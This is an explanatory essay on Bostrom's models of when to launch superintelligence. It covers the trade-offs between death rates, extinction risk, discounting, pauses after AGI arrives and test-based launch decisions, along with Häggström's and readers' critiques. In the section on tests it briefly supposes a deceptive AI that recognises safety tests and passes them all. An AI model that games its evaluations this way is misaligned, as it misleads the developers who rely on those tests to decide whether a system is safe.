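The longest waits tend to come with fairly slow progress, because researchers soon finish most of the work if progress is fast, and waiting achieves too little if it is very slow. Suppose launching has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a hundredth of its value each year. A year's delay then removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5% of people die, so the best choice in the model is to launch immediately and accept the 50% risk.

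That 2.5% is doubtful, however. It would mean about 200 million deaths next year, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. He gets 2.5% by turning an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate, but most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.8%, the formula gives a threshold of about 7% and a wait of about 20 years in the illustration above. The best wait for people now alive is probably somewhat shorter, because their death rate will rise as they age. Even so, the simplification considerably overstates the harm of waiting over the next decade or two.

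An average also hides large differences between people. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to launch within about a month, at a risk of nearly 50%, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch sooner.

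### Minimising the risk of extinction

The wait can be much longer if the aim is to keep humanity from dying out. Suppose there is a background risk *h* of extinction each year, for instance from engineered diseases, and that a successful launch would end it. Humanity's chance of surviving is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)).

This is highest when the risk of launching has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *r*). With a background risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. If the risk of launching starts at 50%, it takes about 39 years to fall that far. This example is also illustrative, since nobody knows any of the numbers well.

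Bostrom lists an earlier model of the same trade-off, published by Binder in 2021. In Binder's model, people should keep waiting while safety is improving faster, in proportional terms, than the background danger accumulates.

The table compares the two aims, using the same starting risk and rate of progress.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Average years left for people alive now | Humanity's chance of survival |
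|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| After 9.5 years (best for people alive now) | 19% | 900 | 80% |
| After 39 years (best for avoiding extinction) | 1% | 545 | 95% |

Waiting the extra 30 years raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points. It also lowers the chance that somebody alive today will live to see a successful launch, from 64% to 37%.

Whether that is a good trade depends on why extinction is bad. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is bad for the people who die, but nobody loses anything by never being born. On an impersonal view, the good lives that people might have had over thousands or millions of years also count as a loss, which could be far greater than eight billion deaths. Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that on the impersonal view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Most people probably hold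 a view in between, and care about future generations without caring about each possible person as much as their own children.

Part of the disagreement is factual, though. If the background risk were 1% a year, someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would launch after 17 years, at a risk of about 9%. People who think the world is already very dangerous can therefore want a fairly early launch for the sake of future generations, as Goertzel does.

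### Impatience and caution

Bostrom next allows for people caring less about years that are further away. With a discount rate of 3% a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, but the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

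If life after the launch would be twice as good, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. Impatience then shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the best wait is 7.7 years, and with 5% it is 5.7. But with 3% discounting, even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify accepting a risk of only about 34%, so people would still wait three and a half years.

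People also tend to be cautious with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. Bostrom represents this with the utility function

*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *x* is the discounted and quality-adjusted length of a life and a higher *γ* means more caution. Drawing on studies in health economics, he sets *γ* to 0.26, which lengthens the 6.7-year wait to 8.4. This is still a bold attitude to risk. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, it would reduce the tolerable risk from 97% only to about 93%.

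### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it more likely that progress will speed up once a general AI exists, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after general AI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5 or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half.

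In one scenario, Bostrom assumes that AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year until then. He works out when to launch if AGI can't arrive sooner, and when to launch if developers can also speed it up. The table gives both dates in years from now.

| Starting risk | Best launch date if AGI takes five years | Best launch date if AGI can come sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 | 0.3 |
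| 20% | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 8.0 |

These results include 3% discounting and the same degree of caution as before. When the starting risk is 50% or less, it is best to reach AGI sooner and then pause before fully deploying it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The lengths of the pauses mostly reflect his assumptions. In all eight of his scenarios, many of the best pauses last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. Nobody has measured how quickly researchers could make an AGI safer, so these numbers shouldn't guide a real decision. Having a real system could still plausibly speed up safety research, as Amodei argues about today's models.

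The plan depends on developers actually pausing. With a starting risk of 20% in this scenario, developers who reached AGI immediately and paused for 1.3 years would launch at a risk of about 10%, but if a rival forced them to launch without pausing, the risk would still be 20%. Developers who took the full five years and did not pause would launch at about 12%. Hurrying towards AGI therefore makes the launch more dangerous unless somebody can guarantee the pause, and 1.3 years is longer than the lead any American company usually has, even over its Chinese competitors.

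The pause should also be longer if people are in less danger while they wait. In a scenario where AGI already exists and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If new medicine had cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Success with specialised medical AI would therefore strengthen the case for delaying general AI. Bostrom doubts that such medicine would come quickly, because trials take time. He thinks AI systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates by helping to cause wars or pandemics. If the death rate doubled, the best pause would fall to 2.6 years.

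### Deciding by tests

Nobody will know exactly how high the risk of catastrophe is when AGI arrives. In another model, Bostrom assumes the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing the test. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing, and wait if it keeps failing.

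Even a crude test like this is informative. The seven risks average 50%. If researchers could run one test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%.

In the scenario where AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. This second result can still be an improvement, because safe systems go into use earlier.

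In the model, each test is an independent chance to catch a dangerous system, so a system with a 95% risk would hardly ever pass several in a row. But a deceptive AI that recognised the tests could pass them all, and developers would then be strongly reassured about the kind of system that should worry them most. Bostrom also stresses that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

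### Growth and survival

Economists have modelled a related choice in which AI's main benefit is wealth. In a 2024 paper that Bostrom summarises, Charles Jones considers how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how much people gain from getting richer.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and can be switched off at any time without losing the gains. People should run it until they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption, because after that a 1% risk of extinction outweighs another 10% rise in consumption. If they now value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, they reach this point after 40 years, by which time the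 total risk of extinction is 33%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, they reach it after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI reduces death rates. They would then be risking their lives to live longer, which rich people usually still want even when more money would make little difference to them. This is why Bostrom's results depend so much on medicine.

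Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could make humanity safer in the long run, and later developed the argument with Philip Trammell. He suggests we live in a "time of perils", when people can build weapons capable of ending civilisation but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the danger in the short term but end this period sooner.

For example, if the period lasts 100 years with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving it. If faster growth halves the period to 50 years and raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the chance rises to 86%. If the yearly risk more than doubles, faster growth lowers the chance of survival.

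This argument applies to background risk. It is a weaker reason to hurry the launch of superintelligence, because the transition risk depends on how much safety work people do first. It could still support faster growth in other parts of the economy, or faster work on vaccines and computer security.

### The people left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, even though he built much of his reputation on arguments about how much they matter. A reader in the online discussion adds that any earlier generation that followed Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of immortality.

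Another reader tested how much the omission matters by rerunning Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, although people would still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Launching immediately was no longer best in any case in Bostrom's table, and every wait grew by at least four years. The waits grew this much because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum, so launching a few years late hardly lowers it. A fairly modest concern for future people is therefore enough to overturn many of the results that favour launching soon.

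Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. But the reader's calculation doesn't require anyone to treat the two groups equally.

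The same reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the killing monstrous, though it is arguably better for future generations because the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to develop, and that some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. Both are reasons to object more strongly to the killing, but they don't make the gamble attractive.

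### Consent

A heart patient normally decides for himself whether to have an operation, but superintelligence would affect everybody, including people who had refused it. Häggström thinks its builders should at least get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all. When a reader in the online discussion raised a similar concern about the surgery comparison, Bostrom said that an analysis of the consequences can inform a choice no matter who makes it. He also expects that the real decision probably won't come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may act on the result.

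Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He thinks an ordinary person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a life of 1,000 years, and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. In Bostrom's formula, refusing a 5% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40 would require a *γ* of about 0.99, far above the 0.26 Bostrom uses. The studies behind Bostrom's figure can't have tested such an offer, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to it.

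People also care about their relatives. Bostrom expects this to make little difference overall, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. But he includes only living relatives, which leaves out a couple's hopes for children they haven't yet had.

### What the launch would bring

All of this assumes that superintelligence would transform medicine. Bostrom admits that he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", but the exact figure matters less than it seems. In the illustration with a 50% starting risk, raising the figure to a million years would increase the threshold only from 19% to 20% and leave the wait at about nine years. Reducing the figure to 60 years would lower the threshold to about 7% and lengthen the wait to 20 years. The result depends mainly on whether superintelligence would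 greatly extend life, which depends on how much clinical trials and other bottlenecks would still limit what it could do.

The result also depends on who gets the treatment. A reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might live to 1,400. If so, the average person's life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and launching now would beat never launching only if the risk were below about one in 80,000. Treatments often become cheaper with time, so this is an extreme case. But Bostrom applies the full gain to everyone from the day of launch.

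Other readers objected that death isn't the worst possible outcome. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to oppress everyone else permanently, or the AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions. In the basic model, a failed launch only ends people's lives. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold would halve. In the illustration, it would fall to just under 10%, and the wait would grow to about 16 years.

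### From the models to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. One reason is that nobody can just choose the launch date. A badly designed pause might drive research underground, exempt the military or create an overhang. Governments might need oppressive powers to enforce it, and a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. With today's short leads, that would be soon. One reader replied that many of the dangers on his list come from pauses that fail, and so are reasons to design a better pause.

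Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for arguing that we should rush ahead, because he can answer any criticism by saying that he was only following one moral view to its conclusions. The criticism has some merit. Bostrom clearly states the paper's limits, but his conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

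The equations don't determine how dangerous a launch would be today or how quickly research is reducing the danger. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who puts today's risk at 5% should launch now, while someone who puts it at 80% should wait 14 years, even if they agree about everything else in the model.
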